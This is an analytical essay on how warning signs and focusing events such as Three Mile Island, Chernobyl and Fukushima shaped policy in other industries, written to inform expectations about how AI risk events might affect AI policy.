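# What warning signs in other industries suggest about how AI risk events shape AI policy

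## What a warning sign is, and what past industries are said to show

In the study of technology policy, a warning sign is an event that raises concern about a technology's risks, whether or not the event itself does harm. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979 is a standard example. The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 is another, though it involved no accident or evacuation. People who work on the risks of artificial intelligence study how governments responded to such events in older industries to help predict what they will do when something goes wrong with AI.

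In *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop, wrote that understanding a new technology and the policy around it sometimes requires understanding a few key events. In his account, activists use these events to argue that the industry carries serious risks. Public support grows, policymakers feel the pressure, and the policies they enact matter to that industry "for at least decades to come".

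Heninger qualifies the start of the claim with "sometimes" but doesn't qualify the end. If he is right, anyone who cares how governments treat AI should care a great deal about a few weeks whose timing nobody can predict. But preparing for those weeks takes effort away from slower work that matters more if he is wrong.

### Warning signs, warning shots and fire alarms

Writers on AI risk have half a dozen terms for these events and use them loosely. The strictest definition of a warning shot comes from *Warning shot*, a topic page on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. It requires a global catastrophe that lowers existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably final) by making people fear worse to come. Hardly anyone uses the term that strictly. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots* (2022) defines a warning shot as a major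 accident that an AI system causes and that falls short of existential catastrophe. The more useful sense is roughly that a warning shot is a warning sign that does real harm, but less than the harm it warns of. The neutral term is risk event, which covers any accident, misuse, discovery or disclosure that bears on a technology's risks, whether or not it alarms anyone.

*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* objects that calling an event a "warning shot" is a conclusion, not an observation. A terrible event is simply a disaster, and a sceptic can dismiss anything less as a small bug that somebody patched. The objection is stronger for recent events than for old ones, because we already know what followed the old ones.

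A fire alarm is a different concept. Yudkowsky, in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), took the idea from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Of eight groups of three, five did nothing, even once the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, while those seated with two actors feigning calm responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thought people held back because they feared looking foolish, and that an alarm bell helps because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He claimed there would be no such alarm for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do. Grace (2021), also of AI Impacts, takes him to mean that no future development will make alarm about it socially acceptable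 rather than embarrassing.

The term "trigger event" comes from the theory of protest. In *The Movement Action Plan*, Moyer (1987) uses it for a "highly publicized, shocking incident" that vividly shows the public a social problem, such as the arrest of Rosa Parks on a Montgomery bus in 1955. Moyer, who trained activists, insists that a movement takes off only if its organisers immediately follow the incident with their own campaign. Political scientists prefer the term "focusing event" for a sudden, striking event that puts a problem before the public and policymakers at the same time.

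Three Mile Island fits some of these terms better than others. It was clearly a warning sign. It also has the main features of a focusing event, since it was sudden, rare and tied to one place, and the whole country learned of it together. It was not a warning shot on the strict definition, and barely one on the looser definition, since Heninger rates its harm as too small to measure. Nor was it much of a fire alarm. In the conference paper *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland (2019), a political scientist who studies disasters, recounts how the nuclear industry presented the accident as a success because the layers of safety equipment had held. People who accepted that account had no reason to be alarmed. Moyer claims that nobody told the public about a similar accident at the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, thirteen years earlier. If so, that accident gave the public no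 warning sign, even though the physics was much the same.

### How AI Impacts codes its cases

Heninger lists twelve entries from six industries. For each, he gives the date the public learned of it, the place, a short description, and his judgement of its relevance, its harm, and the policy it contributed to. Relevance is how closely the event bears on the problem activists wanted to solve. Harm combines reach (local, regional or global) with severity. Severity is "catastrophic" if the event kills most of the people it affects or leaves a large area uninhabitable, "significant" if it kills some people or does severe environmental damage, and "low" if it kills nobody.

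| Industry | Event | Public from | Relevance | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Three Mile Island | 1979 | High | Too small to measure |
| Nuclear power | Chernobyl | 1986 | High | Catastrophic locally, significant regionally |
| Nuclear power | Fukushima | 2011 | High | Significant locally |
| Fossil fuels | Exxon Valdez oil spill | 1989 | High | Significant locally |
| Fossil fuels | Extreme weather | Various | Moderate | Significant to catastrophic locally |
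| Chlorofluorocarbons | Ozone hole | 1985 | High | Significant regionally |
| Genetically modified organisms | Mad cow disease | 1995 | Low | Significant regionally |
| Genetically modified organisms | Dolly the cloned sheep | 1997 | Low | None |
| Research on viruses | COVID-19 lab-leak hypothesis | 2019 | Unclear | Significant globally |
| Research on people | Jewish Chronic Disease study | 1964 | High | Low to significant locally |
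| Research on people | Willowbrook hepatitis study | 1971 | High | Low to significant locally |
| Research on people | Tuskegee syphilis study | 1972 | High | Significant locally |

Some entries have no value on the scale ("too small to measure", "unclear"). A bigger problem is that relevance and harm do little to predict the policy. Dolly the sheep harmed nobody and had little to do with crops, yet Heninger links her to a European moratorium on genetically modified organisms. He records no significant policy change for the lab-leak entry, which concerns a pandemic that killed millions.

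The three medical scandals show this more clearly. In the Jewish Chronic Disease study, researchers in New York injected elderly patients with live cancer cells without their consent. At Willowbrook, researchers deliberately gave mentally ill children hepatitis. Both entries are coded the same for relevance and harm. The cancer study led to congressional hearings, lawsuits and review committees at more research hospitals. According to the list, Willowbrook led to the National Research Act of 1974, which in turn led to institutional review boards, the committees that vet research on people at institutions with federal funding. But the entry for Tuskegee, where researchers left hundreds of black men with syphilis untreated for decades, gives the same act as a result. Both scandals may have been necessary, or one may have been enough. The coding can't show how much each contributed, and the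 same problem arises with mad cow disease and Dolly, whose entries give the same result word for word.

Heninger is more careful in the individual entries than in his opening sentences. He writes that Three Mile Island reinforced safety regulation that was already increasing, and he calls the effect of extreme weather on climate policy unclear. Some entries rest on AI Impacts' own case studies. For the rest, he says that nobody read all of the sources thoroughly or checked that they represent the wider literature. The list is therefore a decent place to find cases, but it is weak evidence of what any of them caused.

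His colleague Rick Korzekwa had already run into the same problem in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023). He noticed that opponents of nuclear power keep citing Fukushima, and that opponents of human challenge trials (studies that deliberately infect volunteers) keep citing Tuskegee. These events may have changed the course of the technologies, or a memorable example may help anyone arguing against a technology, whatever their reasons. Korzekwa says both may be true and that he is not sure how to separate the two effects.

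### How an event could change a policy

Political science has a detailed account of how events lead to policy, and most of it goes back to John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which was based on interviews with people in American health and transport policy. Kingdon described three largely independent streams. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something government should address. In the policy stream, experts and officials develop proposals. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Brookings, 2026) describes the strongest proposals as well thought out, technically workable and easy to implement. The politics stream consists of elections, interest groups and the public mood. When a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide, a policy window opens and large change becomes possible for a short time. People whom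 Kingdon calls policy entrepreneurs join the streams, often with a solution they have held for years while looking for a problem it could solve.

Events belong to the problem stream, along with feedback from existing programmes and indicators such as accident statistics. Kingdon thought that figures alone seldom get officials' attention and that problems need "a little push". In his view, almost anything could provide that push, including a disaster, a symbol that catches on, and a politician's own experience.

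Thomas Birkland found that idea too loose to test, so he kept only disaster-like events and set conditions for them. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) gives his definition of a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and relatively rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of harm that falls or could fall on a particular place or community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public almost simultaneously. The definition includes the word "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will get. Birkland says his theory can only be applied in hindsight, from observed effects. Activists have the same problem with the term "trigger event", and Movement Metrics Research's *Trigger events* allows the term to be applied in hindsight.

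DeLeo and colleagues argue that even COVID-19, for all its deaths, does not meet the definition, because experts had expected a pandemic, it built up over weeks, and it was everywhere. It still took over the agenda of the US Congress and the news media, but when DeLeo and colleagues wrote, it had not yet produced the kind of learning that carries over to similar hazards.

*Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) finds that most focusing events change which issues dominate a field and can mobilize interest groups, some to widen the conflict and others to contain it. This is an effect on attention, which is far short of passing a law. Birkland was more guarded by 2019, writing that events can break a deadlock or speed up a trend, but that they do not make new policy on their own and there is no guarantee that anything will change.

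A single event may not open a policy window, because it can pass for a fluke until a second one suggests a trend. DeLeo and colleagues cite research suggesting that windows tend to open after experience has accumulated. Kingdon found something similar in his interviews. His transport experts mentioned air accidents only in 1979, after a mid-air collision over San Diego in late 1978 and the crash of a DC-10 in Chicago the next year.

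The attacks of September 11, 2001 show how the streams work and why a policy response may not fit the event that prompted it. The hijackers got small weapons past airport checkpoints and entered cockpits through doors that did not lock. Congress did address screening and cockpits, but the most immediate product was the USA Patriot Act, a bundle of criminal-law and intelligence measures. By Birkland's account, the political right had wanted many of them for years. These proposals were ready before anyone had worked out what went wrong, and Congress passed the act well before the commission that investigated the attacks reported. Their readiness mattered more than whether they fixed the failures that had allowed the attacks.

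### Two patterns and three questions

Heninger makes two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that a few salient events do more to set an industry's policy than the steady run of studies, lawsuits and minor accidents around them. The second is that the resulting policy lasts for decades. For example, an industry's rules could come from a single disaster and be repealed after the next election, or they could come from twenty years of committee work and last for fifty.

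Any single case then has to answer three questions.

A law passed after an accident is weak evidence that the accident caused it. It helps to know what the trend was beforehand, whether a draft already existed, and whether places that had no such event adopted the same policy. The response lag, the time from an event becoming public to a binding rule that addresses it, is less helpful than it seems. A short lag may mean that the event was powerful or, as with the Patriot Act, that much of the text had already been written. Looking only at events that were followed by a policy would also make events in general seem more influential than they are.

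Alarm alone doesn't determine what policy follows. A "Sputnik moment", another term on Heninger's list, is an alarm about a rival's technology, and the natural response is to build more of it. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* therefore lists hostility to further AI development as a separate condition, alongside surprise and a public belief that AI was to blame. Institutions also limit which policies are chosen. After the Columbine school shooting of 1999, people blamed guns, video games, parents and school budgets. Congress responded with harsher penalties and money for school security, which Birkland says was because these were among the few things it could readily legislate.

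Public attention fades fast. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described a cycle of alarmed discovery, growing awareness of what the remedy costs, and then boredom, so defenders of the status quo can often just wait. A statute or an agency may outlive the alarm that produced it, though DeLeo and colleagues point out that some post-disaster laws only give more money to existing programmes. Policy lock-in means that a policy or its effects persist after the conditions that produced it have gone, so a policy's age alone does not establish lock-in. Institutional review boards date from the scandals of the early 1970s, and on Korzekwa's account they were still enforcing the ethical objections that keep challenge trials rare half a century later. The first such trial of a COVID-19 vaccine came only after regulators had approved several vaccines by ordinary methods. Whether the boards' persistence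 is lock-in depends on how many people would set up the same boards today.

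## Three Mile Island and nuclear power in the United States

Three Mile Island is a good case for trying those questions because the usual account of it is so simple. There is good evidence that the accident led regulators to write many new rules, but much weaker evidence that it stopped Americans from building reactors for a generation. The usual account makes both claims, and adds that the accident terrified the country even though it hurt nobody.

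### The accident

The plant, on an island in the Susquehanna River, had two pressurised-water reactors. In this design, water under high pressure carries heat from the core to steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water to make steam that drives the turbine. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors, describes the accident in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps feeding Unit 2's steam generators stopped. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically. Pressure began to rise in the reactor's own piping, and a relief valve opened to lower it.

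The valve should have closed once the pressure fell, but it stuck open and cooling water poured out as steam. The control room instruments indicated that the valve was shut. The operators had no gauge for the water level around the core, because the vessel was always full in normal operation. They relied on the level in the pressuriser, the tank that regulates the system's pressure. That level was high, so they assumed that water covered the core.

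The operators then made things worse by cutting back the flow of water from the emergency pumps, because they feared filling the pressuriser completely. They also switched off the main coolant pumps, which had started to vibrate. The water level in the vessel dropped, the core overheated, and part of it melted.

The accident released very little radiation. The NRC puts the average dose at about 1 millirem for the roughly 2 million people in the area, compared with about 6 from a chest X-ray and 100 to 125 a year from natural sources there. A person at the site boundary throughout the accident would have received less than 100 millirem. Researchers at Columbia University and the University of Pittsburgh also found negligible health effects, which matters because the NRC might be expected to play down the harm to defend its own record.

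People living nearby could not know that at the time. *Three Mile Island* (Walker, 2004), a history that the NRC sponsored without restricting its content, describes residents hearing conflicting official statements and sometimes exaggerated news reports. On the third day Governor Richard Thornburgh advised pregnant women and small children within five miles of the plant to leave. About 140,000 people left.

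Many Americans had just seen a similar accident in a film. *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a utility that covers up a near-meltdown, had opened on March 16 in more than 600 theatres. In it, a physicist warns that a meltdown could ruin "an area the size of Pennsylvania". The film gave audiences a way to understand the news from Harrisburg, including the idea that the company might be lying. No one knows how much the film added to the alarm, because we can't observe how the country would have reacted without it.

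### What the investigators and regulators changed

President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate the accident. Kemeny called the NRC "an agency hypnotized by equipment". The NRC's own inquiry, led by the Washington lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, took about 270 depositions and cost $3 million. Walker quotes its conclusion that the agency was "not so much badly managed as it is not managed at all". Both inquiries concluded that the main weakness in reactor safety was management and training, and both recommended replacing the NRC's panel of commissioners with a single administrator.

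Congress never made that change. The Kemeny Commission also did not ask for a moratorium on new plants, which relieved the industry. The accident had created strong demand for action, but the official response was to run reactors better, which did little for people who wanted fewer of them.

Many of the reforms closely matched the failures. The NRC installed dedicated telephone lines from every operating plant because communications during the crisis had been very poor. It required instruments that operators could understand, tightened the licensing of senior operators and used simulators more in their training. It also set up an office to collect operating data, so that warnings like the 1977 problems at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio would not be overlooked. This match is decent evidence that the accident caused the reforms. The evidence is weaker for the stationing of inspectors at each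 plant, since the NRC had started that programme in 1977 and only expanded it after the accident.

Emergency planning took longer, and the result owed as much to American federalism as to the accident. The NRC drew two zones around each plant, one of about ten miles, where people might be exposed directly, and one of about fifty miles, where food might become contaminated. In August 1980, after a response lag of about seventeen months, it issued a rule that it would license no new plant without a satisfactory emergency plan. These plans required the cooperation of state and local governments, which the NRC could not compel. The Senate had voted three times in July 1979 on proposals to let the agency draw up plans for unwilling states, and had narrowly rejected them. A state or county that disliked a reactor could therefore delay it by declining to plan for an accident. The NRC recognised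 this when it adopted the rule and said it expected local officials to be good partners.

The utilities moved faster. Within two weeks their chief executives had formed a committee, and by January 1980 they had their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), with a budget of $11 million and plans for a staff of two hundred. They reasoned that a serious accident at any one plant could destroy all of them, so each company had a stake in how the others ran their reactors. They also hoped that policing themselves would keep the NRC out of their management.

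INPO sets standards, inspects plants and rates them. It relies on executives not wanting to look bad in front of their peers, which a scholar cited by Walker called "management by embarrassment". Executives could also lose their jobs. In 1987 the NRC shut down a reactor at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, where operators had routinely slept on duty, and INPO pressed the utility's board until it replaced the chief executive.

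American reactors produced power 50 to 60% of the time in the 1970s and about 70% a decade later, and emergency shutdowns and workers' radiation exposure fell from the mid-1980s. Walker credits the reforms as a whole for these improvements. The industry's and the government's programmes began within months of each other, so we can't tell from these figures how much INPO contributed.

### Did the accident end reactor building?

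Utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island. Time's *It's dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten*, published a year after the accident, reports 41 orders in 1973, two in 1978 and none in 1979. By this measure, about 95% of the decline came before the accident.

Cancellations followed a similar pattern. Hultman and Koomey (2013), in *Three Mile Island*, found that 40% of American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident, so it can't have caused them. The other 60% could have had any mixture of causes, including those that led to the earlier cancellations.

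Koomey and Hultman (2011) set out those causes at greater length in an earlier essay, *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause...?* Demand for electricity grew by about 7% a year from around 1960 until the early 1970s. After the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979, growth fell to around 3%. Utilities had planned for the old rate and ended up with far too many power stations. They normally aim for 15 to 20% more capacity than peak demand requires, but the national margin reached 35% in 1975 and stayed between 30 and 41% through 1984. Utilities with that much spare capacity had little reason to order any large plant, nuclear or otherwise.

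Interest rates also peaked at around 20% between 1979 and 1981, which made reactors extremely expensive to finance because they took a decade to earn anything. The industry added to its own problems by starting to build some reactors with as little as 10% of the design complete. A 1978 law had also opened the power market to independent generators, so investors increasingly bore the risk of cost overruns that utilities had been able to pass on to their customers. Costs and delays also grew in France, Germany and Britain, none of which had an accident comparable to Three Mile Island.

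The opposing view is that the accident stalled an industry that would otherwise have recovered. The environmental writer Mark Lynas, whom Koomey and Hultman quote, blames Three Mile Island and the anti-nuclear movement for stopping dozens of planned or half-built reactors. A more elaborate version of the argument is that engineers learn to build bigger and better reactors by drawing on a growing stock of scientific knowledge, so a country that stops building also stops learning, and the loss compounds. Some proponents estimate that nuclear power could have displaced enough fossil fuel to avoid 55 billion tons of carbon dioxide and 2.3 million early deaths.

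Figures like these depend almost entirely on how many reactors Americans would have built without the accident. They start from the old goal of 1,000 plants by the year 2000, which was a poor forecast by 1978, when utilities ordered two. The drop in innovation is also hard to attribute to the accident. Interest rates of 20% and the second oil shock, which came the same year as the accident, could explain a slowdown after 1979 equally well. A lack of orders would have hurt research too, whatever its cause.

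The accident's effect is easier to see in the reactors that utilities were already building. Walker writes that the NRC's new requirements added significantly to their costs. Koomey and Hultman accept that the rules raised costs and caused delays, and their construction records show some sign of this. The fastest projects begun between 1966 and 1972 took around five years. The shortest construction time rose sharply for projects begun in 1973 and peaked for those begun in 1974. These projects may have been just far enough along in 1979 and 1980 that changes were difficult, while builders could adapt younger projects more cheaply. Koomey and Hultman call this suggestive but not conclusive, which seems right because the same projects also faced high interest rates.

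The records of orders and cancellations show when the decline began, but the evidence here can't establish whether utilities would have started ordering reactors again, for example in the 1990s, if the accident had never happened. Koomey and Hultman say that probably nobody will ever know exactly how much the accident contributed, although they are convinced that the other factors together mattered more for new orders. Comparisons across countries, discussed again in connection with Chernobyl, even suggest that the 1986 Soviet accident harmed American nuclear power more than Three Mile Island did.

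The Three Mile Island accident plausibly caused some plants to be abandoned, but it is a poor explanation for the lack of new reactor orders. It may also have made it harder for the industry to recover by damaging public trust.

### Signal value

Paul Slovic, an American psychologist who studies how people judge risks, argued in the 1980s that the number of deaths in an accident is a poor guide to its consequences for society. A train crash can kill many people and change very little, because people already know roughly how trains work and how often they crash. A small accident in an unfamiliar technology can have far greater consequences if people take it as a sign that worse accidents will follow. Slovic called this an accident's signal value. It tends to be high when people dread a hazard and feel that nobody, perhaps including the experts, fully understands it. The harm then spreads well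 beyond the victims and the company at fault to the rest of the industry, and sometimes to other technologies.

Three Mile Island was close to ideal on these terms. The harm was tiny, but people learned that a core could melt in an ordinary commercial plant while trained staff misread what was happening. Koomey and Hultman point out that the industry had assured the public that such an accident could not happen in the United States. Reacting to that news can be rational. If experts say an accident is nearly impossible and it then happens, their other estimates may also be wrong, even if the accident did no damage.

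People can draw opposite lessons from the same facts. Birkland recounted that the industry saw Three Mile Island as evidence that the layers of protection had worked. This was true but incomplete, and it would have reassured people more if they had trusted the industry. Trust was already low before 1979, partly because of a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant and the decision of three General Electric nuclear engineers to join anti-nuclear groups.

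The accident's political effect was also less dramatic than is commonly believed. Time reported that in the following year the active anti-nuclear movement grew only slightly, while the number of people who felt uneasy grew enormously. A Harris poll found that most Americans still favoured nuclear power, but that a similar majority opposed new plants in their own communities. In 1956, 69% of those polled had said they had "no fear" of a local plant. The questions differed and much else happened in those 24 years, so the change can't all be attributed to the accident. Still, local opposition matters more than any other kind under a rule that lets local governments hold up a licence.

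Slovic's idea can be used to predict which technologies a minor accident will set back badly, if surveys measure dread and unfamiliarity beforehand. Without those measurements, it can look circular, since one can always explain a big reaction by saying that the signal must have been strong. Even with them, it doesn't predict when the accident will happen or which policy people will favor afterwards.

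### Thirty-three years without a new approval

The NRC next approved the construction of new reactors in 2012, 33 years after the accident, for two units at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. That gap greatly overstates policy lock-in, though people often use it to measure how long the accident's effects lasted. The United States never banned new reactors, and a regulator can't approve plants that nobody asks to build. If orders were scarce mainly because of weak demand and high costs, those causes explain much of the gap.

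The undamaged reactor on the island, Unit 1, went back into service in 1985, after six years of technical problems, lawsuits and local opposition. It is hard to blame such a long delay on anything but the accident. But Unit 1 then ran for 34 years. It closed in September 2019, fifteen years before its licence was due to expire, mostly for commercial reasons. Pell, Hearty and Allard (2022) explain in *Why did the Three Mile Island Unit 1 reactor close?* that fracking had made natural gas so cheap that the plant had been unable to win a place in the regional power auction since 2014. Pennsylvania subsidised renewable energy but declined to subsidise nuclear power. There was no great public outcry in either direction. In a poll that March, 55% of the state's voters thought nuclear energy should be part of its long-term plans.

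The safety measures introduced after the accident have lasted better than the fear it caused. According to the NRC, emergency drills, resident inspectors and INPO were all still in place more than four decades later. Whether this counts as lock-in is debatable, because reactors can still melt down, so the original reason for these policies remains, and many people would adopt them again today. The slow and costly licensing of new designs is a better candidate for lock-in, and both parties in Washington have recently decided to change it.

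### The revival

The ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed in July 2024, required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that licensing would not needlessly limit the use of nuclear energy. It also cut the fees that developers of advanced reactors pay. In May 2025 President Trump went further with an executive order that set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors. The order also required the NRC to overhaul its regulations and reconsider its working assumption that any dose of radiation, however small, carries some risk.

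The NRC has since issued new permits, but few reactors have been built. In March 2026 it approved construction of a reactor in Wyoming for TerraPower, a developer of advanced designs, according to The Western Journal's *AI's Power Hunger Was Just Given a Nuclear Answer*. It later approved a small reactor at Clinch River in Tennessee for the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility. The permit came ahead of schedule, but the utility has not said when it will start building, according to T&D World's *TVA Receives Construction Permit for Clinch River BWRX-300 Advanced Nuclear Reactor*. Much of the near-term growth should come from existing plants. In October 2026 the Department of Energy offered Constellation Energy a conditional loan of up to $5 billion to add nearly 1.1 gigawatts at eight of them, according to Investing News Network's *DOE's US$5B Nuclear Deal Powers Constellation's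 Growth* (2026).

Rising demand for electricity, much of it from data centres, is driving the revival of nuclear power. This is roughly what one would expect if Hultman and Koomey are right that weak demand caused most of the industry's earlier decline. But the federal government is also loosening the rules and lending billions of dollars, so the revival can't show what demand would have achieved under the old licensing system.

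The government is also lending as much as $4.4 billion to reopen three closed nuclear plants. No commercial operator is known to have restarted a plant after decommissioning began. Palisades in Michigan is the furthest along, but its owner began loading fuel in August 2026 and then paused after a fuel assembly tilted. In KSL's *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand*, Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists says the money should go towards safety, since engineers designed these plants for the natural disasters of an earlier era. Jack Spencer of the Heritage Foundation says projects with so many eager customers don't need public money.

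Another of the three is Three Mile Island's Unit 1, now called the Crane Clean Energy Center. Its owner, Constellation, announced a $1.6 billion restart in 2024, and Microsoft agreed to buy the power for twenty years. The NRC finished its environmental review in September 2026 and found no significant impact, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026). Constellation was then still seeking an exemption and three licence amendments, and Tom's Hardware's *US restarts three shut-down nuclear reactors to feed AI data centers* notes that the company can't load fuel without the NRC's consent. Constellation expects to restart the reactor in 2027. The old licence would have expired in April 2034, and the company wants to run the reactor until 2054.

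## Chernobyl and Fukushima: the same accidents, different national policies

Nobody can observe how American energy policy would have developed without Three Mile Island. The next best evidence comes from comparing countries after Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, because dozens of governments faced the same accident at about the same time and responded differently. Italy gave up nuclear power while France kept it, and Chernobyl alone can't explain that difference.

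### Two treaties in five months

Chernobyl's fourth reactor exploded on April 26, 1986, during a safety test. The operators wanted to know whether the turbine, still spinning after a power cut, could run the cooling pumps for the minute or so before the diesel generators took over. Csereklyei (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy*, explains why the reactor's design was dangerous. In most reactors, water cools the core and slows the neutrons, which helps them split uranium, so the reaction dies down if the water boils away. At Chernobyl, graphite slowed the neutrons while the water absorbed some of them, so boiling sped up the reaction.

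The operators at Chernobyl had let the power sink too low and then pulled out nearly all the control rods to raise it again. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the rods went in too slowly, and the graphite at their ends may have boosted the reaction at first. Explosions threw fuel out of the core. The building had no proper containment, and the graphite burned for about ten days.

Chernobyl killed a few dozen people directly. Estimates of the later toll are much higher and much less certain. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* (2016) gives an estimate of tens of thousands of cancers across Europe over 80 years, most of which would be undetectable against the ordinary cancer rate.

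Soviet authorities waited 36 hours before telling local residents about the Chernobyl accident. On April 28 workers at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant detected abnormal radiation, and the Soviet government admitted the accident only after Sweden pressed it. The fallout reached Scandinavia, the Alps and the Welsh mountains, so other governments had their own evidence of the harm and its source and didn't have to rely on Soviet authorities to disclose it.

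Within five months of the Chernobyl accident, states had negotiated two binding conventions through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). One requires governments to notify other countries of an accident that could affect them, which no treaty had obliged the Soviet Union to do. The other covers assistance in a radiological emergency.

An essay in The Option Space, a newsletter that covers AI governance, credits much of this speed to the IAEA. The agency had technical experts whom both Cold War blocs trusted and staff who could draft treaties, and the Soviet Union was already a member. Moscow and Western governments might each have refused to attend a conference called by the other. The Mine Ban Treaty, which had no such agency behind it, took 14 months even with fast-track diplomacy. That comparison is loose, because promising a warning is easier than giving up a weapon, but the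 argument about Soviet membership is persuasive without it.

The conventions were also modest. They would have required Moscow to warn Sweden, but would not have stopped the Soviet Union from building reactors without containment. Reactor owners addressed day-to-day safety separately through the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which copied INPO's system of peer inspections and performance data. The American industry had set up INPO after Three Mile Island, an accident seven years before Chernobyl that led to no treaty.

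### Why Fukushima produced no treaty

On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut off the power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. About an hour later, a 14-metre tsunami flooded the diesel generators that were powering the reactors' cooling systems. Fuel melted in three reactors, and hydrogen explosions released radioactive material. Japan rated the accident at seven, the highest level on the international scale and the same rating as Chernobyl. This time the IAEA's members agreed only on a non-binding action plan.

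Both accidents were rated seven, the highest level on the scale, which makes them look more alike than they were. By the estimates Csereklyei gives, Fukushima released between less than an eighth and a third as much radioactivity as Chernobyl. It heavily contaminated about 600 square kilometres, compared with 13,000 for Chernobyl, and displaced about 85,000 people, compared with 315,000. In the conference paper *The Global Political Aftershocks of the Fukushima-Daiichi Nuclear Accident*, Bratt (2012) attributes Fukushima's rating to the number of reactors and fuel pools involved.

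Other countries suffered less from Fukushima than from Chernobyl, so they had less reason to demand new obligations from Japan. They also already had the treaties on warning and assistance, so Fukushima exposed no equally obvious gap in the law. Either difference could explain the weaker response, but two accidents at the top of the scale are too few to separate their effects.

### What governments did at home

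Italy held a referendum in 1987 and then closed all four of its nuclear plants. France, which depended far more on nuclear power, kept its reactors. By the mid-1980s they supplied roughly 65 to 70% of its electricity, and France sometimes had to reduce their output because it had too much capacity. The later drop in French construction may have been due more to that surplus than to Chernobyl.

Sweden decided to give up nuclear power before Chernobyl and was slow to do it afterwards. A referendum following Three Mile Island led to a decision to close every reactor by 2010. Csereklyei cites the political scientist Daniel Nohrstedt, who concluded that Sweden would not have held the vote without the American accident, but that the parties' short-term interests drove it. Fallout from Chernobyl reached Sweden, but the government did not speed up the closures. A study by the Worldwatch Institute,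 an environmental research group, listed Sweden among the countries that had abandoned nuclear power since Chernobyl (Los Angeles Times, March 1987). But at the end of 2010, about two-thirds of Sweden's reactors were still running.

Chernobyl's fallout changed how some Swedes voted. *The electoral consequences of environmental accidents* (Mehic, 2023) compared municipalities that had received different amounts of fallout. After adjusting for earlier views on nuclear power, the study found that people in heavily contaminated areas were more likely to vote for the Greens. Opposition to nuclear power also rose in those areas, mainly among people who followed the local media closely. This is unusually good evidence that an accident caused a political change, because wind and rain determined where the fallout landed. The Greens entered parliament in 1988, but their gain in votes did not close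 the reactors.

In Germany the Fukushima accident revived a nuclear phase-out that the government had only just dropped. The country's strong environmental movement had campaigned against reactors, especially since Chernobyl, and in 2000 a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens adopted a phase-out. Chancellor Angela Merkel reversed it in 2010 because she feared that Germany would burn more coal and gas. Days after the accident she shut seven older reactors, and in May 2011 she promised to close the rest by 2022. Such a sudden turn is hard to explain without the accident, but it is easier to see why Germany turned towards a phase-out, since its politicians had been arguing over one for more than a decade and had already passed one. Csereklyei considers it debatable how much the coming elections influenced Merkel.

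Japan had planned to raise nuclear power's share of its electricity from about 30% to 50% by 2030. By May 2012 it had switched off every reactor for tests and maintenance. Prime Minister Naoto Kan announced a gradual phase-out, which his chief cabinet secretary called a "private view". The shutdown was expensive for a country with little fuel of its own. The government rationed electricity, imported fuel could add as much as $30 billion a year to energy costs, and in 2011 Japan ran its first trade deficit in more than three decades. Kan's successor, Yoshihiko Noda, kept the promise of a phase-out but said some reactors would have to restart.

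China, which had 26 reactors under construction, suspended approvals for new plants and reviewed the safety of its existing ones, but kept its long-term target. India's prime minister strengthened the regulator and rejected calls to give up nuclear power, despite demonstrations at the site of two new reactors.

Bratt argues that Fukushima accentuated political and economic conditions that already existed in each country. This fits Germany well, and it also fits Italy, where voters in June 2011 rejected a plan to return to nuclear power and defeated Silvio Berlusconi's scandal-ridden government in three other referendums on the same day. Politicians adopted a policy that an organised opposition had given them, and they did so quickly because their parties were competing.

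A lack of energy alternatives did not stop governments from promising to phase out nuclear power, but it made the promise harder to keep. Belgium got about 55% of its electricity from reactors and Japan had few domestic fuels, yet both announced phase-outs. Belgium made its phase-out conditional on finding enough power elsewhere at a reasonable price.

### What the cross-country studies measure

The Guardian's *Has the Chernobyl disaster affected the number of nuclear plants built* (2016) counts 409 reactors that opened worldwide in the 32 years before the accident and 194 in the three decades after it. But reactors take years to build, so much of the drop came from fewer construction starts in the late 1970s, before the accident. According to Scientific American, demand for electricity was also growing more slowly across the developed world, as it had been in the United States before Three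 Mile Island.

Csereklyei avoids the delay by measuring construction starts. She used annual data for 31 countries from 1965 to 2009 and controlled for energy consumption, the previous year's construction starts and fixed differences between countries. She found that Chernobyl had a strong negative effect, while Three Mile Island had a large effect in the United States but none worldwide. Chernobyl's effect ended by 1995 in China and by 1999 in India, but lasted to the end of her data in Belgium, Canada and Germany. She found no negative effect in Japan.

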